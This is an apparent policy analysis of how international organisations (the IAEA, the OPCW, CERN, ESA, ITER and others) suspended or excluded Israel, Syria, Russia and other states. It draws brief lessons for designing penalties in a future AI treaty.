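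By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. They could not say what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which they had estimated at 440.9 kilograms before the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). They had also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant. An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman said cooperation would not improve while the present situation lasted (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026)).

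The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) that inspectors did visit Bushehr in mid-September. The power station, which the Security Council exempted in 2006, runs on Russian fuel. The visit is weak evidence that continuing supply keeps a site open to inspection, because Bushehr is also a working civilian reactor with little to hide, and Iran's main complaint concerns the sites that Israel and the United States attacked. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss a return to inspections while President Trump was threatening further strikes, a dispute unrelated to the suspended fellowships.

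### Israel and its ally

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had accepted the agency's inspections at the site. Israel had not joined the 1968 treaty and did not let the agency inspect all Israeli nuclear sites.

*Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a formerly confidential U.S. State Department report, explains why Iraq failed to get the IAEA to expel Israel. Suspending a member's rights takes a two-thirds majority, so the United States set out to gather a blocking third. When several Latin American governments wavered, the United States warned that it would walk out and reconsider its own part in the agency if the conference suspended Israel. The warning won enough votes to block suspension, and Iraq's supporters settled for a resolution that ended technical assistance to Israel at once and put off the question of Israel's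 rights for a year. It passed by 51 votes to eight, with 27 abstentions.

The assistance Israel lost had been worth about $145,000 in 1980. European governments had proposed ending it as part of a compromise that would also have given more help to Iraq. So the aid cut was the mild option, which even some governments friendly to Israel could accept.

The IAEA's decision to suspend technical assistance to Israel was poorly designed to change Israel's behaviour. In the resolution, *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre* (1981), the agency's members threatened to consider suspending Israel's rights unless it complied with a Security Council resolution that had urged it to put its nuclear sites under safeguards. But they set no condition for restoring assistance, so there was no specific step Israel could take to regain it. The legal basis was also weak. Israel had attacked another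 country's reactor, but it had not misused anything the agency had supplied. The State Department thought the agency's statute gave no grounds for denying assistance to a country because some of its sites were outside safeguards. The Israeli cabinet called the decision "arbitrary and immoral", according to JTA's *Israel Condemns the IAEA for Decision to Suspend Technical Aid*.

The following year Israel's opponents again failed to suspend its rights. They then tried to have its delegation's credentials rejected, as the UN General Assembly had done with South Africa's, which needed only a simple majority. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) describes the vote, held on the last afternoon of the conference, 24 September 1982. Iraq's proposal to reject the credentials at first failed on a 40 to 40 tie. The delegate from Madagascar then said that he had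 been in the room and wished to vote yes. The agency's chief lawyer advised that his vote should count, although the president had already announced the result. The president agreed, an American appeal against his ruling failed by 40 votes to 37, and the conference rejected Israel's credentials by 41 votes to 39.

The British, American and Italian delegations left the hall. Israel had lost its place for the rest of the final day, but the agency's loss was more serious. That autumn, the head of the IAEA told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States, which normally paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, had suspended its contributions and reduced its presence.

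U.S. officials who met on 2 November wanted to change the attitude of the agency's staff and of most of its members before the United States returned, according to the U.S. State Department's *IG on IAEA Reassessment* (1982). President Reagan ended the boycott in February 1983 (The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983)), after the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. American delegates repeated the threat in 1983 and 1985, according to the IAEA's records, and the members did not reject Israel's credentials again.

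Few members could have protected an ally in this way. The United States had no veto in the IAEA, and in 1981 and 1982 it lost every vote that needed only a simple majority. It prevailed because the agency could not easily do without its money, technology and support. An AI regime that relied on one or two countries for most of its chips and models would be at least as vulnerable to this kind of pressure. A supplier could protect an ally without special voting rights by threatening to leave and withdraw its computing power. Spreading the supply among more countries would help, though few countries can currently act as suppliers.

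The American threat protected Israel's rights but not its $145,000 in technical assistance, presumably because Washington did not think that sum was worth walking out over.

### Medical and safety exemptions

The IAEA exempted more kinds of work each time it cut assistance. In 1981 it ended all assistance to Israel. In 1994 it cut assistance to North Korea but exempted medical projects. In 2007 it cut assistance to Iran but exempted medical, food, farming, safety and humanitarian work.

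One argument for exemptions is that a patient in Tehran has no influence over the enrichment plant at Natanz. Exempting safety projects also protects other members, since radiation from a badly run reactor can cross borders. Exemptions can help to build a majority for a suspension, because governments that would refuse to cut off a cancer clinic may agree to cut off a planning workshop. They also give the suspended member a reason to stay, since it would lose its remaining projects by leaving. Iran kept 33 projects in 2007 and stayed in the agency, whereas North Korea left. Two cases are weak evidence, especially as Iran had other reasons to stay, but the mechanism is plausible.

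However, exemptions can remove most of the penalty. If an agency's help consists mainly of medicine, farming and safety, exempting them leaves very little to suspend. Exempted aid may also free money for other uses. A government that no longer has to pay for a radiotherapy course can spend the savings on centrifuges, though the sums are so small that the effect must be tiny.

Exemptions would be harder to police for AI than for nuclear aid, which is fairly specific. A test for foot-and-mouth disease can't be used to enrich uranium, but a chip that analyses scans in a hospital's data centre can also train a prohibited model. An AI regime could therefore exempt hosted medical services more safely than the chips themselves. But hospitals, schools and farms would probably use a large share of the computing power, so a generous exemption might again leave little to withhold.

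### Small losses and valued programmes

| | Israel, 1981 | North Korea, 1994 | Iran, 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistance stopped | All | All except medical | 10 projects, with limits on 12 more |
| Annual value | About $145,000 | No figure in the agency's chronology | Not significant, according to Jahn |
| Larger pressure at the time | Threat to its rights as a member | Threat of UN sanctions; offer of reactors and oil | UN sanctions |
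| What the government did next | Kept some nuclear sites outside safeguards | Left the agency | Continued to enrich uranium |

None of these governments ever said how much its nuclear programme was worth to it, but Iran's conduct gives a rough idea. In 2015 the US Treasury Secretary, Jack Lew, estimated that sanctions had cost Iran more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012, or about $50 billion a year. Iran bore this for about three years before it accepted the nuclear deal. Even on the generous assumption that the assistance it lost in 2007 was worth $1 million a year, the government later tolerated a loss some 50,000 times as large. North Korea risked losing up to $1 billion a year from Japan, and Israel regarded its nuclear programme as a guarantee of survival. No plausible increase in the IAEA's aid budget would have made the loss of aid comparable to these stakes.

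Members may also have agreed to cut assistance partly because doing so hurt them and the target so little. China opposed UN sanctions on North Korea but abstained when the Board voted to cut the country's assistance. Developing countries joined the consensus on Iran, and European governments offered to end Israel's assistance to avoid something worse. This makes effective penalties hard to design, because if a benefit is valuable enough that losing it would deter a violator, the violator's friends also have more reason to protect it.

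According to DW, only North Korea, Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Iran lost assistance over suspected bomb-making in the agency's first 50 years. All three governments wanted a weapon, or at least the option of one, badly enough to defy the whole system. Any government that held back for fear of losing its assistance would not be on the list, so these cases cannot show how often the threat worked. The other members' compliance cannot show this either, because most of them have never wanted a bomb and would presumably comply without any assistance.

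The cases do support the narrower conclusion that losing a small amount of unrelated help will not stop a government that has already invested heavily in a forbidden programme. Lesser violations may be different. A ministry that files its reports late or forgets to declare a laboratory has little to gain from the lapse, so the prospect of losing a training programme might make it more careful. To find out, a researcher would have to look beyond famous crises and compare minor lapses among members that depend heavily on the agency's help with those among members that do not.

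## Taking away votes and offices: Syria and the chemical weapons organisation

The OPCW has little aid to cut, so the penalty its members imposed on Syria in 2021 took away only its vote and its right to hold office. Syria is the only member to have received this penalty. The case also covers the restoration of rights, a stage that treaty drafters can easily neglect. The Executive Council, a smaller body that meets several times a year, and the Conference of all members made the main decisions.

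| Date | Decision | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July 2020 | Council, EC-94/DEC.2 | Gave Syria 90 days to complete three measures |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference, C-25/DEC.9 | Suspended three rights until Syria completed all the measures |
| 30 November 2023 | Conference, C-28/DEC.12 | Added limits on chemical exports to Syria |
| 8 October 2025 | Council, EC-110/DEC.1 | Allowed faster destruction of weapons and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension |
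| 28 November 2025 | Conference, C-30/DEC.8 | Let the Council decide on the basis of progress |
| 9 July 2026 | Council, EC-112/DEC.7 | Restored the three rights |

### The attacks and the deadline

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared a stock of chemicals and 27 production facilities, and the OPCW verified the destruction of both. But investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations held Syrian forces responsible for three chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

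The joint investigation ended later that year. In 2018 the OPCW's members told the organisation to identify perpetrators itself, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. The team establishes facts, but it is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the convention, as its fifth report explains (OPCW, 2026). Governments have to decide what follows from the facts.

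The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. On 24 March a Syrian jet dropped a sarin bomb that affected at least 16 people. The next day a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of the town's hospital, affecting at least 30. A second sarin bomb, on 30 March, affected at least 60.

The Council reasoned that if Syria had sarin bombs in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed everything in 2013 and 2014. This gave the members something to demand, since Syria could not undo the attacks but could still correct its declaration. In July 2020 the Council voted to give it 90 days to do three things:

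1. declare the facilities where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
2. declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had;
3. resolve every outstanding question about its original declaration.

In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of them.

### What Syria lost and what it kept

The Conference approved the suspension by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those against, according to the Oman Observer. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 68 out of 102. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, it would have needed 91 votes in favour and failed. The penalty passed because 34 governments abstained rather than voting against it, and some of them might have opposed a harsher one.

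Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, seek a Council seat, or hold office in any of the OPCW's governing bodies. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that it could still attend meetings and submit documents. The OPCW also continued to investigate attacks that Assad's government blamed on its enemies. In June 2024 it announced that it had found insufficient evidence of chemical weapons in two incidents the government had reported in 2017 (OPCW, 2024). Syria still had to declare and destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors.

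In practice Syria lost very little. Its vote had been one of 15 on the losing side, and the right to stand for the Council is useful only to a state that others are willing to elect. Russia lost its seat in 2023 without being suspended.

### Assad's remaining years

The suspension did not persuade Assad's government to cooperate. The Conference had demanded that it work with the Identification Team, but no member of the team entered Syria until February 2025, after Assad had fallen. The OPCW Council's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former regime, a period that includes several years before and after the 2021 vote.

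The gaps in the declaration also remained. From 2014, inspectors raised 26 issues, some involving potentially large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions. They had resolved only seven by mid-2026.

In November 2023 the Conference adopted a proposal from 48 countries for collective measures, including restrictions on transfers of chemicals to Syria. The proposal still referred to Syria's "continued possession and use" of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2023). The members' decision to add a second penalty suggests that the first had not worked.

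It is harder to establish whether Syrian forces used chemical weapons again. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, Mohammad Katoub, the new government's OPCW representative, said in November 2025 that the most recent documented attack took place in Khattab, a village near Hama, on 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell.

The OPCW's findings do not confirm this date. The latest incident named in OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (March 2026) is an alleged attack at Tallet al-Kbayneh on 19 May 2019, which investigators were still examining. They were also preparing a report on 16 incidents that the document does not date, so Khattab could be among them.

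The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), a monitoring group, counted 217 chemical attacks by the regime up to 30 November 2024 (*Between Pain and Agony*, 2024). SNHR also recorded an air strike on Khattab on 4 December, in which missiles killed one man. It accused the regime of breaking the rules against indiscriminate attacks but did not cite the ban on chemical weapons. Katoub may have meant a separate attack the next day, but the date he gave remains an allegation.

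Even if he is wrong, the suspension deserves little credit for a halt in chemical attacks. The attacks that the Identification Team had attributed to Syrian forces by January 2026 all took place in 2018 or earlier, years before the vote. A ceasefire in March 2020 had also stopped most of the heavy fighting in the north-west, so the army had less reason to use chemical weapons.

### How Syria regained its rights

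Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Four days later the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, reminded the Council that Syria had never declared its full chemical weapons programme (OPCW, 2024).

The new government accepted that it had inherited the old one's duties. Al-Sharaa received Arias in Damascus on 8 February 2025, and the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, attended a Council meeting on 5 March, according to Yeni Şafak (2025). Inspectors began visiting sites that month. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW suspected that more than 100 others had been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

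OPCW teams had visited 19 locations and collected six samples and over 6,000 documents by early January 2026, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). In November, Katoub had given higher figures of 23 sites and more than 30 samples, but he may have included the work of Syrian teams.

Katoub, who had just reopened Syria's mission in The Hague, asked the members to restore Syria's rights without waiting for the next annual Conference. They agreed, and OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) transferred the decision from the Conference to the Council.

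The most important discoveries came after that. Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more in March, totalling over 50,000 pages, according to the OPCW's monthly report for April. The following month's report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026), describes how inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

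The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. Qatar drafted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it. On the same day, the Council approved arrangements for inspecting the two storage sites and verifying the destruction of some of the weapons.

### Whether Syria met the conditions

Syria did not meet the original conditions. Under the 2021 decision, the Conference would restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures. The OPCW (2025) was still repeating this requirement in July 2025. On 24 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Council restored the rights, the Director-General reported that Syria "had not completed any of these measures". The June amendment partly addressed the second measure. But Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues were still open on 29 June, so Syria had not completed the third.

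By then the members had changed the test for restoring Syria's rights, because their November 2025 decision let the Council act "taking into account any progress made". *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that when the Council did so, the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. The members judged the new government by its conduct and still required it to complete the unfinished measures.

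The members had good reason not to insist on the original conditions, which would have kept a cooperative government suspended because of what its predecessor had hidden. They had written those conditions in 2021 for a government that was concealing what it knew. The new government did not know what weapons it had, and its officials had to search for them too. In January 2026 it emerged that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Some of the 19 open issues may take years to resolve, and a few may prove impossible to resolve if the evidence no longer exists.

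They may also have been closer to the wording of the convention, which allows a suspension only until the state "undertakes the necessary action". This could mean starting the action, whereas the 2021 decision required Syria to complete it.

But "any progress made" is a loose standard. It worked here because almost everyone wanted the same result. *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026) reports that the American, British and Russian delegates all welcomed the decision at a Security Council meeting in September. A successor government with fewer allies could do as much and remain suspended, because the standard doesn't specify how much progress is enough. The Conference declared that its decision set no precedent, though the next suspended state will surely cite it.

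An AI treaty could avoid this improvisation by setting separate conditions for what a government can do and what it can only try to find out. For example, a new government that discovers its predecessor's forbidden model can open the data centre and its records at once, but may never be able to rule out a hidden copy of the weights. The treaty could restore the state's vote once it had opened the site, and require it to keep searching for copies, under inspection. Members could withhold riskier benefits, such as large amounts of pooled compute, until inspectors were more confident.

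### A symbol or an incentive

Reuters' description of the penalty as largely symbolic fits the Assad years well. Assad's government had fought a civil war for a decade and was under heavy American and European sanctions. It was unlikely to reveal a secret weapons programme, and with it evidence of war crimes, to recover one vote among 193. It had completed none of the three measures when a rebel army overthrew it.

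The case for the penalty depends on its effect on other states. One claim is that it upheld the ban on chemical weapons by attaching a public consequence to breaking it. Eighty-seven governments voted for the suspension, but nobody can say whether it deterred any other state. It also did not settle the facts for the governments that opposed it. Russia supported restoring Syria's rights, but at the September meeting its delegate still doubted the evidence against Assad's government.

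Syria remained under obligation while suspended, so its next government inherited the duties along with the weapons. This was valuable, and some credit the suspension for it, but the duties came from the convention and from decisions that the Council and the UN Security Council made in 2013. They would have bound the new government even if Syria had never lost its vote. At most, the members chose a penalty that left those duties intact.

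The suspension probably had some influence on the new government by giving it something to work for. Katoub said openly that Damascus wanted its full membership rights back, and he pressed for an early decision. A government seeking acceptance abroad has an obvious use for formal recognition of its good behaviour. Assad had little hope of acceptance and did not want such recognition on those terms. The same small benefit can therefore matter to one government and not to another in the same country.

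But the new government had much stronger reasons to cooperate. In March 2025 American officials gave it a list of conditions for partial sanctions relief, including the destruction of any remaining chemical weapons. The United States lifted most of its sanctions later that year. The EU restored the trade provisions it had suspended in 2011, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Syria*. On 8 July 2026, the day before Syria regained its vote, the US administration notified Congress that it had decided to remove the country from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Western governments were rewarding Syria in several ways at once, so the effect of the vote cannot be separated from that of the other rewards.

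The new rulers also had their own reasons to open the sites. Assad's forces had used chemical weapons against opposition-held areas, and Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that "we are the victims, not the perpetrators". He said that the government wanted to keep the weapons from falling into the wrong hands and was preparing the first trial over their use. The government might have opened the sites even if its rights had been intact.

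Syria's new government also needed practical help. The OPCW listed the equipment, training and expertise that Syria lacked for the work, and by April 2026 other members had given or pledged €64.3 million to a fund for the OPCW's missions there. The suspension had not affected this kind of help. Cutting it off as well would have made it harder for the new government to do what the members were asking.

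Syria's conduct after it regained its vote in July 2026 is a modest test of whether the vote was its main reason for cooperating. If it was, Syria might have slowed down. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014. By October Syria had submitted about 100,000 documents, according to the Syrian state news agency report *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). In early November an OPCW team identified what it believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

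This suggests that the vote was not the main incentive, although five months is a short time and Syria still wants something from the OPCW. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias as Director-General, told the Conference in November that the aim was to normalise the handling of Syria's case. Syria can now vote like any other member, but it remains under special scrutiny until that happens.

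## Shutting a state out of shared science and international bodies: Russia after 2022

Syria had little that the OPCW's other members needed, but many countries depended on Russia. When it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia was preparing to launch a European rover to Mars, building parts for a fusion reactor in France and running the engines that keep the International Space Station in orbit. It also sat on the governing councils of many international organisations.

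Nearly all the bodies that penalised Russia did so because of the invasion, and mostly not because it had broken their own technical rules. Russia had not, for example, stolen data from CERN or refused to deliver parts for the reactor. The cases are therefore good evidence of what it takes to exclude a powerful state and what losses follow, but weaker evidence of whether the threat of exclusion makes members obey a treaty.

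### Suspension and expulsion by political bodies

The Council of Europe is the clearest exception, because its members treated the invasion as a breach of its statute. Article 3 of the statute requires members to respect human rights and the rule of law. PACE's *The Russian Federation can no longer be a member State* explains that the other governments may suspend a state that seriously violates Article 3, ask it to withdraw, and end its membership if it refuses.

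On 25 February 2022, 42 of the Council of Europe's 47 member states voted to suspend Russia's rights of representation, and only Armenia joined Russia in voting against, according to Wikipedia's *Russia in the Council of Europe*. On 15 March the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, called for Russia's exclusion by 216 votes to none, with three abstentions (Ukrinform's *PACE votes for excluding Russia from Council of Europe*). Russia announced its withdrawal the same day. The member governments expelled it anyway on 16 March, in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2* (2022). If they had accepted the withdrawal instead, Russia would have remained a member until the end of the year.

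An earlier and milder penalty had ended badly for the organisation. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, PACE voted 145 to 21, with 22 abstentions, to take away the Russian delegation's voting rights (Kyiv Post). The delegation stopped attending, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its dues of about €33 million a year. In June 2019 PACE let the delegation back with full rights, although Russia still held Crimea. Many supporters of its return feared that Russia would otherwise leave and Russians would lose access to the European Court of Human Rights. By 2022 the members were willing to accept the loss of both Russia's dues and the Court's protection for Russians.

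The UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council on 7 April 2022 by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions (UN News, *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council*, 2022). Abstentions did not count, so the decision needed two-thirds of 117 votes, or 78. India, Brazil and South Africa abstained, and China voted against. The only earlier suspension was Libya's in 2011, according to The Moscow Times' *UN General Assembly Suspends Russia From Human Rights Council* (2022). After the vote, a Russian diplomat announced that Russia was giving up its seat. Russia stood for election to the council again in October 2023 and lost, with 83 votes.

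### Losing elections

Members can also remove a state from a governing body without a penalty clause, by electing another state. The OPCW's members did this in November 2023, when Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council and Ukraine won a seat.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has a council of 36 states. In 2022 eleven countries stood for the eleven seats reserved for major aviation powers. Ten received between 147 and 152 votes in a secret ballot, according to FlightGlobal. Russia received 80 and needed 86, so it lost even though there were enough seats for every candidate. The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025) reports that Russia tried again in September 2025 and got 87 votes when it needed 93. If both thresholds were bare majorities of the votes cast, Russia's support was about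 47 percent each time. Russia is not listed in ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028*, so it will probably have to wait for the next general election in 2028.

Some ICAO members also had complaints about aviation itself. The Herald mentions interference with satellite navigation signals, which Russia denies causing. In May 2025 the council had found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Because the ballot was secret, it is not clear how many governments were voting about aviation and how many about the war.

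Elections have some advantages for those who want to exclude a state. Nobody has to prove a violation, and a government can vote against a powerful friend without admitting it. But the losing state does not know what it would have to do to regain its seat, so elections are a poor way to change its behaviour. The state also loses little. Russia, for example, is still a member of ICAO and can join the council's discussions of matters that particularly affect it, though without a vote. Elections could not exclude a leading state that had a permanent seat on an AI treaty's council.

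### CERN and the lapsed agreement

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and had a five-year cooperation agreement with it. Such agreements renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. They also halted exchanges of money, materials and staff, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In December 2023 they decided to let the agreement end, and it expired on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine.

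Russian institutes had worked with CERN under formal agreements since 1967, helping to design, build and run its detectors. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, estimated that replacing Russia's planned contributions would cost 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, plus 50 million francs over several years for upgrade equipment (Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024)). CERN could afford this, since it spends more than a billion francs a year. Other institutes also had to learn the Russian teams' work, and Mnich thought that science might suffer in a few cases.

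The exclusion had a large gap because CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. JINR is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees. The two organisations may continue existing joint work but can't start new projects or bring in new people. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, points out that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for acquiring, or trying to acquire, items for the Russian military. Supporters of the exception see it as a channel that both sides may need later. A treaty body that suspended a state from pooled compute would also have to decide whether to keep working with any international institute on that state's territory.

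### The Mars rover

The European Space Agency (ESA) had far more to lose. Its partnership with Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, covered ExoMars, a mission to look for signs of past life on Mars. Europe had built a rover, the Rosalind Franklin. Russia was to supply the rocket, the launch and the lander, according to *Europe ending cooperation with Russia on life-hunting Mars rover*.

The ExoMars rover was weeks away from being shipped for launch when the war began. On 17 March 2022 ESA's council unanimously suspended its cooperation with Roscosmos on the mission, citing the "present impossibility" of carrying it out (ESA's *ExoMars suspended* (2022)). It ended the partnership on 12 July. Russia responded by threatening to stop using a European robotic arm on the space station, SpaceNews reported. Roscosmos lost its part in the mission and had no use for the lander it had already built.

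The ExoMars rover was due to land on 10 June 2023, according to The Space Review's *Secrets of ExoMars*. It will now leave Earth no earlier than late 2028, six years behind schedule. Even starting on a replacement lander was awkward, because the Russian lander was in Turin with a European computer and radar inside that only Russian specialists could remove. ESA expected the specialists in January 2023, but they did not come (Copernical).

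Europe replaced some of the Russian help with help from NASA, which offered a rocket, braking engines and heaters that protect the rover from the Martian cold. The Planetary Society, an American group that promotes space exploration, estimates that this contribution is worth $375 million, according to *NASA renews commitment to Europe's life-hunting Mars rover despite Trump budget cuts*. That figure does not include what Europe must spend on a new lander. The mission now depended on the US government, and it was at risk again when President Trump's budget proposal for 2026 would have cancelled the American contribution. NASA confirmed its commitment in November 2025 and approved the project in April 2026, and ESA was testing a prototype lander that May (RussianSpaceWeb).

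### The fusion reactor and the space station

Russia kept its place in two larger projects. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and each of the others bears 9.1 percent. The members contribute nine-tenths of this as finished parts and buildings instead of cash (ITER).

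The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) has no article on suspending or expelling a member. A member can withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. Members also give one another irrevocable licences to use inventions from the project in publicly funded fusion research, and these licences would be hard to withdraw as a penalty.

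Russia continued to deliver parts for ITER, the nuclear fusion project in France. On 1 November 2022 it shipped a ring-shaped magnet nine metres wide and weighing 200 tonnes (*Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project*, 2022). The magnet should have left in May, but the organisers had trouble finding a ship. The EU's auditors warned that Russia's role could bring delays and extra costs. ITER's spokesman told Science|Business that other Russian deliveries were running only weeks late, and that the magnet's delay would not hold up the project because it did not need to be installed for several years.

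ITER's cooperation with Russia has since grown. In June 2026 ITER signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre, to study how to control the hot gas inside the reactor and to prepare joint training. Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, visited the site on 16 July with a delegation that included the director of JINR (ITER (2026)).

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries run the International Space Station under a 1998 agreement, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1998). Each partner owns and controls the parts it supplied, and its right to use the station comes from what it contributes. Russia therefore does not need the others' permission to use its own modules.

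NASA says that the Russian segment of the International Space Station needs American power, while Russian engines maintain the station's altitude and carry out its manoeuvres, according to *Ars Technica editor*, Sundries' summary of an analysis by the journalist Eric Berger. In 2022 an American cargo craft could push the station higher but could not keep it pointing in the right direction at the same time. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, threatened to end the cooperation, but neither side ended it.

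In August 2025, Russia and the United States planned to operate the International Space Station together until 2028. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that they extended the plan by two years in July 2026, although air leaks on the ageing station had strained relations. In November, NASA confirmed that Americans would keep flying on Russian spacecraft and Russians on American ones, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026).

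### Why Russia stayed in some projects

Russian officials attribute their country's secure place in ITER to the project's agreement. Anatoly Krasilnikov, who runs Russia's ITER centre, told the state news agency TASS that the agreement does not provide for expelling a partner. Another Russian scientist told TASS that this was the main difference from CERN, and that Russia's equipment would be very difficult to replace. Both men have an interest in giving this explanation, but it is worth testing against all four projects.

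| Project | How the others could exclude Russia | What they stood to lose | Other decision-makers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | Let a five-year agreement expire | Modest funds and some expertise | Mostly European states | Excluded in 2024 |
| ExoMars | End one joint mission | Rocket, launch and lander | European states | Excluded in 2022 |
| ITER | No clause | Parts designed for one reactor | Include China and India | Stayed |
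| Space station | No means of taking over Russia's modules | Engines that hold it in orbit | United States, Europe, Japan, Canada | Stayed |

Whether partners kept working with Russia seems to have depended more on what would happen while they replaced its hardware than on how much they relied on it. ESA relied on Russia to launch and land its rover, which can wait in storage for six years, and still ended the partnership. The space station has a crew on board and cannot wait for new engines. ITER could wait, but somebody would have to build replacements for the Russian parts, and the project was already years late.

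The lack of an expulsion clause does not fully explain why Russia stayed in ITER. Members may respond to a material breach even without such a clause, but Russia was keeping its promises to ITER, so the others had no breach to act on. For the same reason, a clause allowing expulsion for breaking ITER's rules would not have helped them. CERN's members did not need a clause or a breach, because their agreement with Russia had an end date.

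Politics among the other members probably mattered as well. The European states that dominate CERN and ESA largely agreed about the war. ITER's members include China and India, which did not join the Western sanctions and would have been unlikely to vote Russia out even if the treaty had allowed it. Disagreement among members cannot explain why Russia stayed in the space station partnership, because every other partner had imposed sanctions on it. The most convincing explanation there is that the partners and Russia depended on each other.

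Governments setting up pooled compute could learn from both arrangements. If each member supplies an essential component, as in ITER, every member has a reason to keep the project going, but it is hard for the others to penalise anyone. If members join for fixed terms, as Russia did at CERN, the others can let a violator's term run out. That might take years, so shorter terms would be better, with spare capacity to replace whatever the violator supplied. However, a member that has done nothing wrong might also fail to get its term renewed.

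### Scientists and students

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion, including several hundred from JINR. When the agreement ended, fewer than 350 people in the programme still belonged to a Russian institute, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). CERN excluded institutes, not nationalities, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could keep working with CERN.

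Colleagues spent two and a half years helping people find such jobs. About 90 succeeded and could stay. Some had signed statements against the Russian government, which made it dangerous to go home. Other researchers who had lived near Geneva for years lost their visas when they lost their link to CERN. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, though CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their theses. These measures reduced the harm to individuals without restoring the Russian institutes' access. An AI regime could adopt similar measures for researchers whose state is suspended.

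The wider effect on Russian research is hard to measure because the obvious metric, the number of papers Russian institutes publish jointly with foreign ones, can be misleading. In spring 2023 CERN's experimental teams decided to leave Russian institutes off their author lists, although the cooperation agreement still had more than a year to run. A database that assigns papers to countries by institute would therefore show a collapse in joint work while that work was still going on. Big physics experiments publish so many papers that one such decision can noticeably change a country's total.

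Even an accurate count would not isolate the effect of exclusion. Physics Today notes that many collaborations dwindled simply because moving money, equipment and people had become difficult. Some Russian scientists had emigrated, so their later papers would count towards another country.

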